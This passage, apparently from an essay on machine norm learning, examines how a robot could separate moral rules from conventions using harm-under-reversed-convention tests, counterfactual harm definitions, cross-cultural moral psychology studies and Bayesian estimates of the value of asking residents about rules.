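As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turiel's account leaves a good deal unexplained, including how a child knows which motives would justify a push and why she prefers that a stranger be unhurt. Even if she does prefer this, it doesn't follow that people ought not to hit. A girl who wins a race leaves the runner-up worse off than if she had stayed at home, but few people would say she did anything wrong.

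Suppose the child in the village has somehow concluded that hitting is wrong at her school. Turiel does not explain how she gets from there to the judgment that it would still be wrong at a school that permits it, and this is the most important gap in the village case. When she imagines the act undone, she compares two scenes under the same rules, so she needs a further step to reach a conclusion about different rules.

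### Reversing the convention

That step is to imagine changing the convention as well as the act. It depends on a distinction drawn by Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Intrinsic harm is harm that an act does to others whatever conventions are in force, while contingent harm is harm that it does only because a particular convention is in force. Torturing a puppy would hurt it even if everyone in the community approved, but wearing pajamas to school would do no harm if everyone thought it was fine.

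A learner can turn this distinction into a procedure.

1. Predict how other people fare under the local convention if someone does the act, and how they fare if she does the usual thing instead. The difference is the present harm.
2. Imagine the convention reversed, so that people accept or expect the act.
3. Predict the same two results again and take the difference.
4. Compare the two differences. Harm that remains after the reversal is intrinsic, and harm that disappears is contingent.

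If W is the welfare of the people affected and c is the convention, the harm is

h(c) = W(usual alternative, c) − W(act, c).

The three cases below use made-up numbers. In the first, a blow causes the victim 10 units of harm through pain. Where the village forbids hitting, she suffers 2 more units because she feels that the attacker has publicly wronged her.

| Victim's welfare | Village forbids hitting | Village approves of hitting |
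|---|---|---|
| Someone hits her | −12 | −10 |
| Nobody hits her | 0 | 0 |
| **Harm from hitting** | **12** | **10** |

Reversing the convention removes the insult but not the pain, so 10 of the 12 units of harm are intrinsic. *Representations of moral violations* similarly explains that authority and consensus can't make such an act acceptable because an unprovoked punch in the face does harm in any culture.

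The second case is a driver in Britain who considers driving on the right.

| Other drivers' welfare | Others keep left | Others keep right |
|---|---|---|
| She drives on the right | −100 | 0 |
| She drives on the left | 0 | −100 |
| **Harm from driving on the right** | **100** | **−100** |

Driving on the right is disastrous in the first column but, after the reversal, is the only safe choice in the second, so none of the harm is intrinsic to the act. The third case has the same pattern with much lower stakes. A guest bows to a host who expects a handshake, and the host takes the bow as a snub.

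| Host's welfare | People shake hands | People bow |
|---|---|---|
| Guest bows | −1 | 0 |
| Guest shakes hands | 0 | −1 |
| **Harm from bowing** | **1** | **−1** |

A learner that stopped after the first step would see present harms of 12 for hitting, 100 for driving on the right and 1 for the greeting. It could set a cutoff that excluded the greeting, but any cutoff low enough to classify the rule against hitting as moral would also classify "keep left" as moral, because driving on the right does about eight times as much harm. The learner would then be very confident that "keep left" holds everywhere, and would drive on the left even in France.

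A machine can use present harm to roughly identify what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call important rules, which it should protect first while it remains in the village. But present harm doesn't show which rules the machine should keep following when it leaves.

Harm was a good guide to children's answers in the Santa Cruz preschools, where the children disagreed with the judge about only 3 of 46 events. If the agreement was equally good for both kinds of rule, learning that a rule prevents injury or loss should multiply the odds that it is moral by about 14. That is strong evidence, but only a starting assumption about an unfamiliar rule. A single violation during the month when the council suspended the rule would cancel it out, because that favors a conventional rule by 15 to 1.

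### What has to change along with the rule

The procedure can go wrong if the learner changes too little in the imagined world. If it imagines that Parliament has rewritten the law but every British driver still keeps left, driving on the right would do as much harm as before, and "keep left" would look like a moral rule. For a coordination convention, the learner has to change what other people do as well as what the authority permits.

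It also matters whether the learner reverses a convention or only removes it. Without a convention, half the drivers might keep left and half right, so either choice would cause others a harm of 50. The roads would be dangerous, but neither side would be worse than the other, so h would be zero. This is why the procedure compares two acts under one convention rather than life under two different conventions.

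Wearing shoes indoors is a mixed case, because only part of the harm depends on the rule. Suppose a guest's muddy shoes cause the householder 3 units of harm under the village's rule, 1 from cleaning the floor and 2 from annoyance at the guest's disregard for the rule. If the convention changed overnight, only the 1 unit from cleaning would remain. But a village where people had always worn shoes indoors would probably have doormats and floors that are easy to sweep, so the remaining harm would be smaller. The learner's estimate of the harm without the rule therefore depends on how long the imagined community has had to adapt.

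Whether stealing still does harm after a convention is reversed depends on which convention the learner reverses. If the village permits people to take one another's bicycles, but residents still own bicycles and plan their days around them, a woman who finds hers gone is still harmed, because she can't get to work. If the learner abolishes ownership instead, and everybody takes the nearest bicycle, she takes another one and loses very little. Children who say that stealing would be wrong even without a rule against it are presumably imagining the first village, since Turiel's question removes the prohibition but not ownership.

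Adults also differ in how readily they make such reversals. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin asked Americans to imagine a country where everyone had agreed that a certain behavior was fine, and to say whether it would be wrong for someone raised there. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would still be wrong in that country, but scores were unrelated to judgments about selling counterfeit concert tickets. The researchers suggest that some people find it harder to set aside the rules they live under. The correlation was weak, at about −0.14, and it did not reappear for pajamas in a smaller second sample, where few people called them wrong in the first place. If the explanation is correct, the procedure will sometimes classify a rule as a convention when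 the people who follow it would say it holds everywhere if they read the question quickly.

### Harm or strong feeling

Nichols, who ran the table manners experiments, offered a different explanation in *Norms with feeling* (2002). He argued that children learn both kinds of rule from other people, and that emotion then makes some of those rules seem independent of authority. People find it upsetting to think about a child in pain, but not about pajamas. If he is right, any rule against something that arouses strong feeling should seem independent of authority, whether or not the act harms anyone.

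Nichols tested this prediction with disgust. Participants read about ordinary moral transgressions, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as wearing pajamas. They also read about Bill, who spits into his water glass at a dinner party and then drinks from it. Nichols asked whether this would be acceptable if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants judged Bill's behavior more like the moral transgressions than the conventional ones, although they gave disgust as the reason. In a second experiment, participants who were less easily disgusted, according to a questionnaire, were more likely to accept the behavior if the hosts allowed it.

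Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) doubted that Bill's behavior was harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they repeated the experiment and asked whether his action had negatively affected anyone. In their sample, 71% said it had affected the other guests. Those who saw harm were more likely to say that Bill should not spit even if the hosts allowed it.

Royzman and colleagues then changed the order of Nichols's second experiment. Participants who have just condemned a man for spitting may describe themselves as more easily disgusted, so the researchers gave them the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story. Disgust sensitivity no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong without a norm against it or in a country that accepted it, but ratings of present harm did.

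These results undermine Nichols's example, which needed an act that was disgusting but harmless, but they are weaker evidence about what causes what. Someone who already thinks spitting is wrong may look for a victim when an experimenter asks for one. The guests' disgust may also be the harm that participants had in mind, in which case feeling still matters, but as an effect on the guests. The hosts' permission doesn't prevent that disgust. To find out whether this harm is intrinsic, we would need to know how guests who had grown up with the custom would react.

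If moral judgment needs feeling, people who lack sympathy should have trouble telling moral rules from conventional ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that ten imprisoned psychopaths responded to moral and conventional transgressions in the same way, but a later study of 109 offenders found that psychopathy scores did not predict performance on a version of the task. Blair also found in 1999 that children with psychopathic tendencies distinguished the two kinds of transgression normally.

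Royzman and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with dilemmas in which the only way to save a relative is to do something most people find disgusting. If the stronger feeling determines the verdict, highly squeamish people should more often let the relative suffer, and highly sympathetic people should more often choose the rescue. In three studies, participants' emotions predicted their choices poorly. Their estimates of how badly each option would affect the people involved predicted those choices better.

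Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, try to reconcile the two sides. They treat harm as intuitively perceived and separate bodily arousal from the judgment that a particular act is disgusting. After a placebo-controlled drug experiment, they suggest that arousal may have no direct effect on moral judgment but may give such reactions more weight. Psychologists also disagree about which harmful acts people condemn. Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, defend their account against studies meant to show that existing models fail.

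If harm separates moral rules from conventions, a machine in the village has to predict what a violation does to people. If Nichols is right, it has to predict how people feel when they think about a violation, and it should expect them to keep some rules about food and bodies that prevent no injury. The two approaches agree about hitting and driving but differ on acts that people judge wrong though harmless. For those acts, the reversal procedure would probably label as conventions some rules that people say no authority could change.

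### What a machine needs to run the procedure

A person can easily imagine a village with different customs. To do the same, a machine needs a causal model, a representation of what causes what, that it can change in one place and run forward. The model must represent that a law changes where people drive, that where they drive determines who collides, and that a law does not change people's capacity to feel pain. A model that has only learned which things occur together in British traffic could not predict what happens when everyone switches to driving on the right.

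A machine predicting how a community classifies its rules should use the community's beliefs about cause and effect, even if it uses different ones to predict injuries. Some Hindus, for example, believe that a son who eats chicken shortly after his father's death prevents the father's soul from reaching salvation. According to this belief, the act would do grave harm even if a local council permitted it. Royzman and colleagues cite fieldwork in which priests who were willing to imagine that the living cannot affect the souls of the dead tended to say that such acts would then no longer be wrong.

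The machine also needs a measure of other people's welfare. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count only material payoffs when they separate important rules from silly ones. A machine using that measure would ignore the offense a bow causes, so it would assign no harm to bowing under either convention and have no reason to shake hands in the village. If the measure includes offense, the harm is 1 in the village and disappears under the reversal, so the machine has a reason to follow the custom in the village and drop it elsewhere.

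Finally, harm needs a baseline, because a person is only worse off compared with something. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, built the comparison into a definition for machines. The designer chooses a default action. After an act has led to outcome y, the machine asks what outcome y′ the default action would have produced in that same case, and calculates

harm = Σ P(y′ | what happened) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y)).

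U is the value of an outcome, and the sum runs over the outcomes that the default might have produced. The maximum keeps benefits to some people from cancelling out harm to others.

One example compares two treatments for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). The second cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have the same survival rate, but the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

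Survival rates alone cannot distinguish these treatments, however many patients the trial includes. A doctor needs to know how the deaths came about, for instance from signs of an allergic reaction. Measuring harm therefore has its own identifiability problem, and the causal model needs information from other sources to solve it. Richens and colleagues also proved that machines whose objectives ignore such counterfactuals will choose needlessly harmful actions after some changes in their environment. When the researchers used a method that penalized counterfactual harm to choose drug doses, the doses were significantly less harmful than the standard method's and no less effective.

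Their definition compares acts within one world, so the reversal procedure has to apply it twice, once under each convention. The choice of default can change the result. Compared with a handshake, the bow leaves the host worse off by 1. But walking past him in silence might leave him worse off by 2, so the bow is a benefit if silence is the default.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares outcomes with a default level of welfare and asks whether the act caused the person to fall below it. This solves some puzzles about what the alternative would have been, but the default can itself depend on convention. A waiter who receives no tip falls below the level he expects in New York, but not in Tokyo. If a machine uses local expectations as the default, it must reverse them whenever it reverses the rule. Otherwise, a missing tip will look like an intrinsic harm.

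### Inferring welfare from behavior

The designers could specify the measure of welfare themselves, but they might prefer the machine to learn it from what people seek and avoid. Villagers try to avoid being hit, and householders go to some trouble to keep shoes off their floors. Inverse reinforcement learning could infer a numerical measure of welfare from these reactions, just as it inferred a penalty for breaking the rule from people's compliance.

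The ambiguity has then only moved from the person who might break the rule to the person who would mind. Suppose a householder's efforts show that a pair of shoes on his floor harms him by 3 units. The mud could account for 1 unit and the breach of custom for 2, or the mud could account for all 3. The machine has watched him only while the rule had backing, so every split of the 3 units predicts the same efforts.

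When the harm is offense, the test is nearly circular. The householder will stop taking offense once the village drops the rule if he regards it as a convention, but not if he regards it as moral, because he will think the guest is still doing wrong. The machine therefore can't predict his welfare after the reversal without information about which kind of rule he takes it to be, which the procedure was meant to determine.

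Pain is different, because the machine can learn about it from those who don't know the convention. A baby cries when someone hits her but doesn't care about a guest's shoes. A dog yelps when kicked, and a foreigner who has never heard of the council's rules still flinches from a fist. Their reactions show how an act affects someone whose experience of it isn't shaped by local rules, which an adult villager's reactions can't show. Medical knowledge about injuries, which comes from outside the village, helps in the same way.

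This evidence covers only part of what people count as harm. A baby cannot be humiliated by a nickname or let down by a broken promise, and a foreigner may miss an insult because he doesn't know what the words imply. These harms depend on what the victim understands, and much of that understanding comes from living under local conventions. The machine could observe people who move between communities, but that requires the same kind of variation it lacked for the rule itself.

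Behavior also doesn't determine how large one person's harm is relative to another's, because rescaling the values of someone who always takes the best option changes none of her choices. This doesn't matter when only one person is affected, since tripling h cannot change its sign. But suppose a party harms a neighbor by 2 in lost sleep and benefits a guest by 1 in enjoyment, for a net harm of 1. If the guest's scale should have been three times as large, the party does a net good of 1, yet both people would behave as before. If people sometimes choose at random, the scale does affect their choices, but it then measures how consistently a person chooses, and a more consistent person does not necessarily suffer more.

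The machine also cannot take it for granted that people avoid what is bad for them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational agents applies to victims as well as rule-followers. Someone who flinches from a blow could in principle enjoy blows and always act against his own wishes. Nobody believes this about hitting, because we already assume that injured people who cry out are suffering. A machine that starts with the same assumption can separate the rule against hitting from the rule about shoes without observing anyone outside the village, but the assumption has to come from its designers or from what people tell it.

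## Whether people's own judgments fall into two kinds

The calculations so far have assumed that each rule in the village is moral, conventional or a fixed mixture of the two. Residents' opinions may not divide so neatly. Turiel's interview classifies a rule clearly only when the answers about authority and place support the same classification. If they usually do, and if both depend on whether the act harms someone, the observer lacks one fact about each rule, but the observer lacks several if the answers often diverge or vary between communities and individuals.

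### Condemning acts that seem harmless

In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood near the University of Chicago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they asked about food, dress, forms of address, funeral rites, wife beating and many other practices, with follow-up questions similar to Turiel's. Both groups treated kicking a sleeping dog as a moral transgression. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a widow who ate fish two or three times a week, or with a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Hindus considered both acts serious and answered the follow-up questions in a way that fitted the moral pattern, and they treated hardly any rules as conventions.

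Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Hindus believed that the son's meal endangered his father's salvation. They also regarded fish as a "hot" food that could arouse a widow's desire and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this reading, the Hindus and the Americans both condemn harm, but the Hindus consider more acts harmful.

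If the reply is right, each rule is still either moral or conventional, and a machine that knew the local beliefs could work out which by asking whether breaking the rule would still be wrong if the convention were reversed. But behavior does not reveal those beliefs. Two widows may both avoid fish, one for the sake of her husband's spirit and the other because widows in her town do.

A determined defender of the distinction can also find some belief about harm behind almost any prohibition. In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias therefore told participants stories about offensive acts without an obvious victim, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked whether anyone was hurt, who and how. They compared Philadelphia with two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Participants in Recife were the most likely to treat the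 acts as moral transgressions, and those in Philadelphia the least likely. In all three cities, poorer participants were more likely to do so than richer ones, and social class made much more difference than the city did. A learner that collected one set of opinions for all of Philadelphia would miss most of this variation.

Haidt and colleagues used two tests for a moral judgment. They asked whether someone should stop or punish the person who did the act, but Turiel's collaborators reject that test because people punish breaches of both kinds of rule. They also described a country where people often do the act and a country where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right. That measures generalizability. Haidt and colleagues never asked whether an authority could make the act acceptable, so their results cannot show that participants thought no authority could.

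Turiel himself, with Hildebrandt and Wainryb, found a harder case in 1991, when they asked American high school and college students about incest, among other topics. Many said it was wrong even in other countries and even where the law allowed it, but they appealed to psychological normality, the biological or religious order, or custom, and seldom mentioned harm, justice or rights. The researchers decided to reserve the word "moral" for more typical cases. That choice of terms makes no difference to a machine that has to predict where a rule holds. It would be wrong about these students if it treated every rule without a victim as one that an authority can lift.

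### Asking about authority in Mongolia and China

Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, asked about authority, place, harm and unfairness in the same study. The 266 participants, all students in Ulan Bator, Mongolia, each read two short stories. Students who called an act wrong then considered two changes. In one, an authority they trusted and respected said the act was not wrong. In the other, the person who did it lived in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong.

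| Act | Called it wrong | Still wrong after both changes | Of these, saw neither harm nor unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | 41 of 43 | 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Cleaning a toilet with an old national flag | 40 of 42 | 34 | 14 of 30 |
| Eating one's dog after a car killed it | 37 of 47 | 25 | 3 of 23 |
| Eating noodles by hand at school | 27 of 41 | 18 | 13 of 17 |
| Calling a new professor by the informal "you" | 35 of 41 | 23 | 6 of 23 |

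Some totals in the last column are smaller because not everyone answered the later questions. The flag and noodle results support Haidt, since many students condemned these acts everywhere without seeing a victim. The dog result does not, because 20 of the 23 students saw harm or unfairness in a meal the owner ate alone. The flag result also calls for caution because some students may have pictured a Mongolian abroad who was still using the Mongolian flag.

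More surprisingly, students called an act wrong 430 times across all twelve stories but said only 14 times that a trusted authority's view would change this. None of the 62 answers changed for the noodles and the informal "you", which the researchers had chosen as conventions. Students were more willing to make allowances for place, and in 21 of those 62 answers they accepted the act in a country where everyone else did. By Turiel's scoring, none of the 62 answers is a clear judgment of convention.

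Berniūnas and colleagues suggest that students may reject an authority's view of a convention because the informal "you" strikes them as an unjustified insult or a threat to an important hierarchy, and because eating noodles by hand seems indecent. The wording of the question could also matter. An authority who says that an act "is not wrong" gives an opinion, whereas a council that lifts its rule about shoes changes the rule. A student might think a respected elder mistaken about table manners and still accept a school's decision to let pupils eat with their hands.

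A larger study in China found a similar gap between answers about authority and answers about place. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) gave 566 university students in Shenyang three stories each, from a set of 21. They asked whether the act in each story would still be wrong if society in general, and the people the student respected, thought otherwise. They then asked whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it.

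| Act | Wrong whatever one's own society thinks | Also wrong in a country that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a disabled person | 98% | 95% |
| Spitting | 95% | 87% |
| Cheating in an exam | 86% | 72% |
| Being loud on a bus | 76% | 48% |
| Interrupting a teacher | 74% | 48% |
| Breaking a dress code | 63% | 39% |

For the last three acts, about a quarter of the students thought that their own society could not make the act right but that another country's customs could. These students would fit neither of Turiel's two patterns.

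Spitting scored higher on both questions than cheating in an exam. The students did not see it as plainly harmless, since they rated the suffering it causes at 4.6 on a seven-point scale. But they rated it 6.5 for being "uncultured", and across all the stories this rating predicted firm condemnation better than ratings of harm or unfairness did. English and Chinese terms may also divide conduct differently. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, by Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, found that typically immoral and typically uncultured behavior differ much more in American English than under the nearest Chinese terms. A later comparison, *Moralization East and West*, found that Chinese participants strongly treated uncultured behavior as a moral matter, while Americans and Lithuanians did not. Footage of people not spitting could therefore look the same in China and Lithuania,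 although viewers in the two countries would give the rule a different status.

### Harmful acts that permission excuses

The opposite challenge to Turiel concerns acts that clearly hurt someone. Kelly and colleagues noticed that researchers had taken almost all their examples of harmful acts from the schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each of them two versions of one of nine scenarios. In six of the scenarios, an authority forbade the act in one version and allowed it in the other.

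| Act | OK when forbidden | OK when permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in mock interrogations | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Each participant judged both versions, so at least 49% must have judged the commandos differently when the orders changed. Judgments of prisoner abuse and hair-pulling were closer to Turiel's prediction, since more than four in five participants still rejected each act when it was permitted.

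Distance in time or place also affected people's judgments. In one scenario, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. Many participants accepted this on a ship 300 years ago but not on one in 2004. The effect was much smaller for slavery, which 11% accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. The difference is statistically significant, but most participants condemned even ancient slavery, so their judgments still fit Turiel's account. Kelly and colleagues also asked about eating dead relatives as part of a funeral ritual. 74% accepted this in a distant culture and 56% in northern California, which fits poorly with Nichols's idea that strong feeling makes people extend a rule everywhere.

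These figures call for caution, partly because answers in all but three of the scenarios depended on which version participants read first. Permission also changes more than the rule about hurting people. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is both hurting them and disobeying his superiors. If new orders permit the abuse, he is no longer disobeying. Participants who then call the training acceptable may have objected mainly to the disobedience.

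Another interpretation, from Mongolian study researcher Paulo Sousa and his collaborators, is that people treat harm as a moral transgression only when they think it unjust. Berniūnas and colleagues illustrate this with a dentist who causes pain to repair a tooth and another who causes pain to steal a gold one. If participants thought that authorized interrogation training wronged nobody, they could approve of it without believing that a general could make injustice acceptable. The Mongolian data give this view modest support. Seeing an act as unfair predicted that a student would condemn it regardless of authority and place, but seeing it as harmful did not. However, judgments of unfairness and harm went together so often that the researchers could not cleanly separate them.

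Fessler, Barrett, Kanovsky and ten co-authors (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested whether distance and authority affect how people judge acts. Five of the seven societies were small-scale communities. The researchers reasoned that condemning an act benefits a person mainly within their own community, so they predicted that people would judge recent, local acts most severely and take account of what local authorities say. In every society, judgments became milder when the researchers described an act as more distant in time or place, or as approved by an authority.

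Jared Piazza and Sousa objected that most participants had not softened their judgments at all. Fessler's team answered that the effect persisted in six of the seven societies even when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. Both can be right, because the average judgment can soften even if most people's judgments don't change.

That possibility creates a new difficulty for the observer in the village. Suppose 70% of residents hold the rule about shoes as a moral rule and 30% hold it as a convention. While the rule is in force, 4.7% of entrances break it, as before. When the council suspends it, the rate rises to

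0.7 × 0.047 + 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.252.

The rate would be the same if every resident held a mixed rule with α of about 2.1 and β of about 1.9. To tell a divided village from a village of half-committed people, the observer has to follow individuals. The same resident would break the rule on both of two given visits 16% of the time in the divided village, because a minority commits most of the violations there, compared with 6% in the half-committed village. With the rule in force, the two villages would look identical on this measure too.

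### Rules that bind only members

Religious rules separate the two properties in another way. The Orthodox Jewish children mentioned earlier, whom Nucci and Turiel interviewed for a 1993 study, believed that no authority could lift some of their religious rules, but that these rules did not bind outsiders. Such rules are limited more by who a person is than by where she is, so an Orthodox traveler may keep her dietary rules in every city she visits. An observer who follows her will conclude that the rules hold everywhere, while one who watches the other diners will conclude that they are local.

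A learner has to record who is acting as well as where to represent such a rule. If the villagers think the rule about shoes binds villagers wherever they go, and nobody else, then the robot that moved to the city might remind its owner to take off her shoes but should not remind the guests. The robot cannot discover this from a record that contains only villagers at home.

The same act can also have a different status in different religious communities. In a 1987 study that Kelly and colleagues cite, Mordecai Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the answers in the moral pattern when asked about mixed-sex bathing. They did so even for addressing a teacher by first name, which is one of Turiel's standard examples of a convention.

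Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, avoided Turiel's questions, arguing that researchers who use them to decide which religious rules are moral have already taken a side in the dispute. They asked people whether they agreed with a norm and then whether that judgment was moral or of some other kind. They first tried the method on 690 philosophers and 199 other Americans, with 20 norms that ranged from honor killing to eating pasta with one's fingers. Both groups separated norms about unjustified harm and infringements of freedom from norms about prudence, authority and ways of life.

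Levine and colleagues found that the pattern varied across religions. Mormon and Muslim participants counted their religious norms as moral, Jewish participants did not, and Hindu participants did not seem to make the same kind of distinction. This is good evidence that religious people do not all classify their norms the same way, but weaker evidence about transfer, because someone can call a rule non-moral and still refuse to break it when an authority permits it. The Orthodox children's answers suggest that some people do this.

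### Whether moral judgment is a natural kind

A defender of the two-way division can accept many of these exceptions. Gold and water are natural kinds, meaning their members share underlying properties that science can discover. A chemist starts with obvious samples of gold, looks for properties that most of them have and most other things lack, and concludes that some law holds those properties together. Kelly and colleagues suggested that Turiel's work could be read the same way. His group started with obvious moral transgressions and found that generality and independence of authority usually went together.

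The philosopher Victor Kumar developed this defense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that such a cluster of properties can have exceptions. A few rules about religion or table manners would then be no more damaging than an unusual sample. Stephen Stich, one of Kelly's co-authors, thinks the problem is more serious, because the properties stopped occurring together when researchers asked about whipping and military abuse instead of hair-pulling. Researchers have also done little or no testing of many rules that people take very seriously, including rules about blasphemy, marrying a cousin and speaking ill of the dead. The encyclopedia treats the question as open, and the data from Mongolia, China and Kelly's survey support that view.

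When answers cluster, a learner can use one to help predict the other. The Mongolian counts give a rough idea of how much this helps. Of the 430 judgments that an act was wrong, 77% extended to a country where everyone accepted it. The share was 79% among the 416 judgments that stayed the same when a trusted authority disagreed, so knowing that a judgment did not depend on authority added almost nothing to the prediction. Of the 14 that changed, only 2 extended to such a country. Dependence on authority was therefore much more informative, but it was rare in this sample. The researchers chose the stories, so another selection could give different percentages, and the students' reluctance to defer to authority may partly reflect the wording of the question.

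### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define norms in three steps, without using harm or authority-dependence.

1. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent.
2. A sanction is any remark or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, including gossip that its target never hears.
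3. A behavior is normative if a society-wide convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative.

On this account, driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Skillful woodworking can be a norm because other people encourage it, without being a convention, because woodworkers also have physical reasons for their methods, such as wanting a stable chair. Bystanders do much of the sanctioning, so norms can also cover offenses without victims, such as those against gods, institutions or nature.

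Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state in agreed words, from implicit ones, which they cannot. For example, a road may have a posted limit of 65 miles per hour while drivers expect one another to do 75. The distinction matters for g, the variable that records backing, because g has so far covered both the council's rules and the villagers' practice. The council can repeal an explicit rule quickly, but neighbors may go on disapproving of shoes in the hall for years. Someone who says that an act would be wrong even with permission may be reporting a pattern of disapproval that she expects to outlast the official rule.

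This could explain some of Haidt's interviews, in which people ran out of reasons for condemning a harmless act but did not change their minds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these people were following an implicit norm that conflicts with their explicit norm that acts are permissible if they are neither harmful nor unfair.

Laws can also turn into habits of judgment. Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow an unpopular new law at first only when someone might enforce it, but after enough repetition to follow it even when alone. In the earlier notation, some of β, which needs backing, would shift to α, which does not. If one observer saw the rule suspended a year after its introduction and another saw it suspended a generation later, they might classify it differently and both be correct.

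According to the theory, a newcomer can learn by noticing what people approve and disapprove of, including when they gossip. A robot that had just arrived in the city could learn this way that nobody minds shoes. The method would work less well for the rule against hitting if the robot had to shove somebody before it saw any disapproval. In the village, the method would give the robot a fuller record of what the neighbors disapprove of under the existing rules, but it would not show what they would disapprove of without those rules.

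### Four descriptions of one rule

If authority-dependence and generalizability can vary separately, each village rule has four possible descriptions. The table gives the probability that a villager breaks the rule under each one. As before, she gains 1 by breaking the rule and loses 4 if she breaks it where she thinks it applies.

| Description of the rule | Village, rule in force | Village, council permits the act | City where everyone accepts the act |
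|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent of authority, general** | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| **Independent of authority, local** | 4.7% | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| **Dependent on authority, general** | 4.7% | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| **Dependent on authority, local** | 4.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The third row would fit a rule that a religious authority could lift but that its followers think holds everywhere until then.

The observer has seen only the first column of figures, which is the same in all four rows, so the probability of each description hasn't changed. Suppose the four descriptions start out equally likely, the council suspends the rule, and the observer sees three residents comply. The probability that the rule is independent of authority rises to about 98%, but this is split evenly between the top two rows, which give opposite predictions about the city.

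The psychological dispute affects how a learner should fill this gap. If Turiel or Kumar is right, the middle rows are uncommon, so evidence about authority is also evidence about place, and knowing whether an act does harm helps the learner choose between the top and bottom rows. If Shweder and Haidt are right, harm is a less reliable guide, and the learner has to estimate the probabilities again for each community. The results from Kelly and Fessler suggest that it may also have to do this for each person and kind of harm. On Leibo and colleagues' account, the missing columns concern what people would approve of if official rules or local practice changed. All these positions are compatible with the same first column.

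A robot can act without settling which of them is correct. The earlier method for deciding when to drop a prohibition used p, the probability that the rule is moral. With four descriptions, p should instead be the probability that the rule holds in the new context. For the city, p is the sum of the first and third rows, which is 50% if all four are equally likely. For the village after the council has lifted the rule, p is the sum of the first and second rows. The robot may therefore need a different p for the same rule in each place, even if it never decides whether to call the rule moral.

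## Asking about rules, stating them and building them in

The moral and conventional hypotheses about indoor shoes predict the same behavior while the rule is in force, but different answers to the question "Would it be all right to wear shoes indoors if the council and the householder allowed it?" A resident who treats the rule as moral should say no, and one who treats it as a convention should say yes. Residents only have to imagine the case where g = 0, so the council does not have to suspend the rule.

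### What one answer is worth

If residents report their own view correctly nine times in ten, the probability of a "no" is 0.9 when the rule is moral and 0.1 when it is a convention. One "no" therefore favors the moral hypothesis by 9 to 1, compared with 3.5 to 1 for one act of compliance during a suspension. Questions also work for rules that no council would suspend as an experiment, because asking whether hitting would be acceptable with permission hurts nobody.

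The robot should ask about the change it will face. Before it moves to the city, it should ask the generalizability question, which is whether wearing shoes indoors would be wrong in a place where everyone does it. Asking about both authority and place can distinguish the four descriptions of a rule. Suppose the four start out equally likely, and a resident says that indoor shoes would be wrong even with the council's permission but fine in the city. The probability that the rule is independent of authority but local then rises from 25% to 81%.

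An answer is useful only if it could change what the robot does. The table uses the losses given earlier for wrongly dropping or needlessly keeping each rule. It assumes the robot starts with a 50% probability that the rule still holds in the new place, then hears one answer that is 90% reliable.

| Rule | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after one answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't hit people** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
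| **Don't wear shoes indoors** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Keep left** | 50 | 10 |

Asking one resident about hitting doesn't help the robot, because it should keep the rule whatever the resident says. If the resident says that hitting would be fine, the probability that the rule still holds falls to 10%, but the robot should drop the rule only if that probability is below about 1%. It would need three independent answers of this kind to drop the rule. One answer about which side to drive on is far more useful, because the robot has no safe choice until it hears one.

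### Misleading answers

Ninety percent is too high for some speakers. The four-year-olds in the 2026 experiment rejected the teacher's permission almost as often for conventional breaches (64%) as for harmful acts (70%). Even if these percentages were exact, one "not okay" would favor the moral hypothesis by only 1.09 to 1, and the observer would need 25 such answers in a row to reach 9 to 1.

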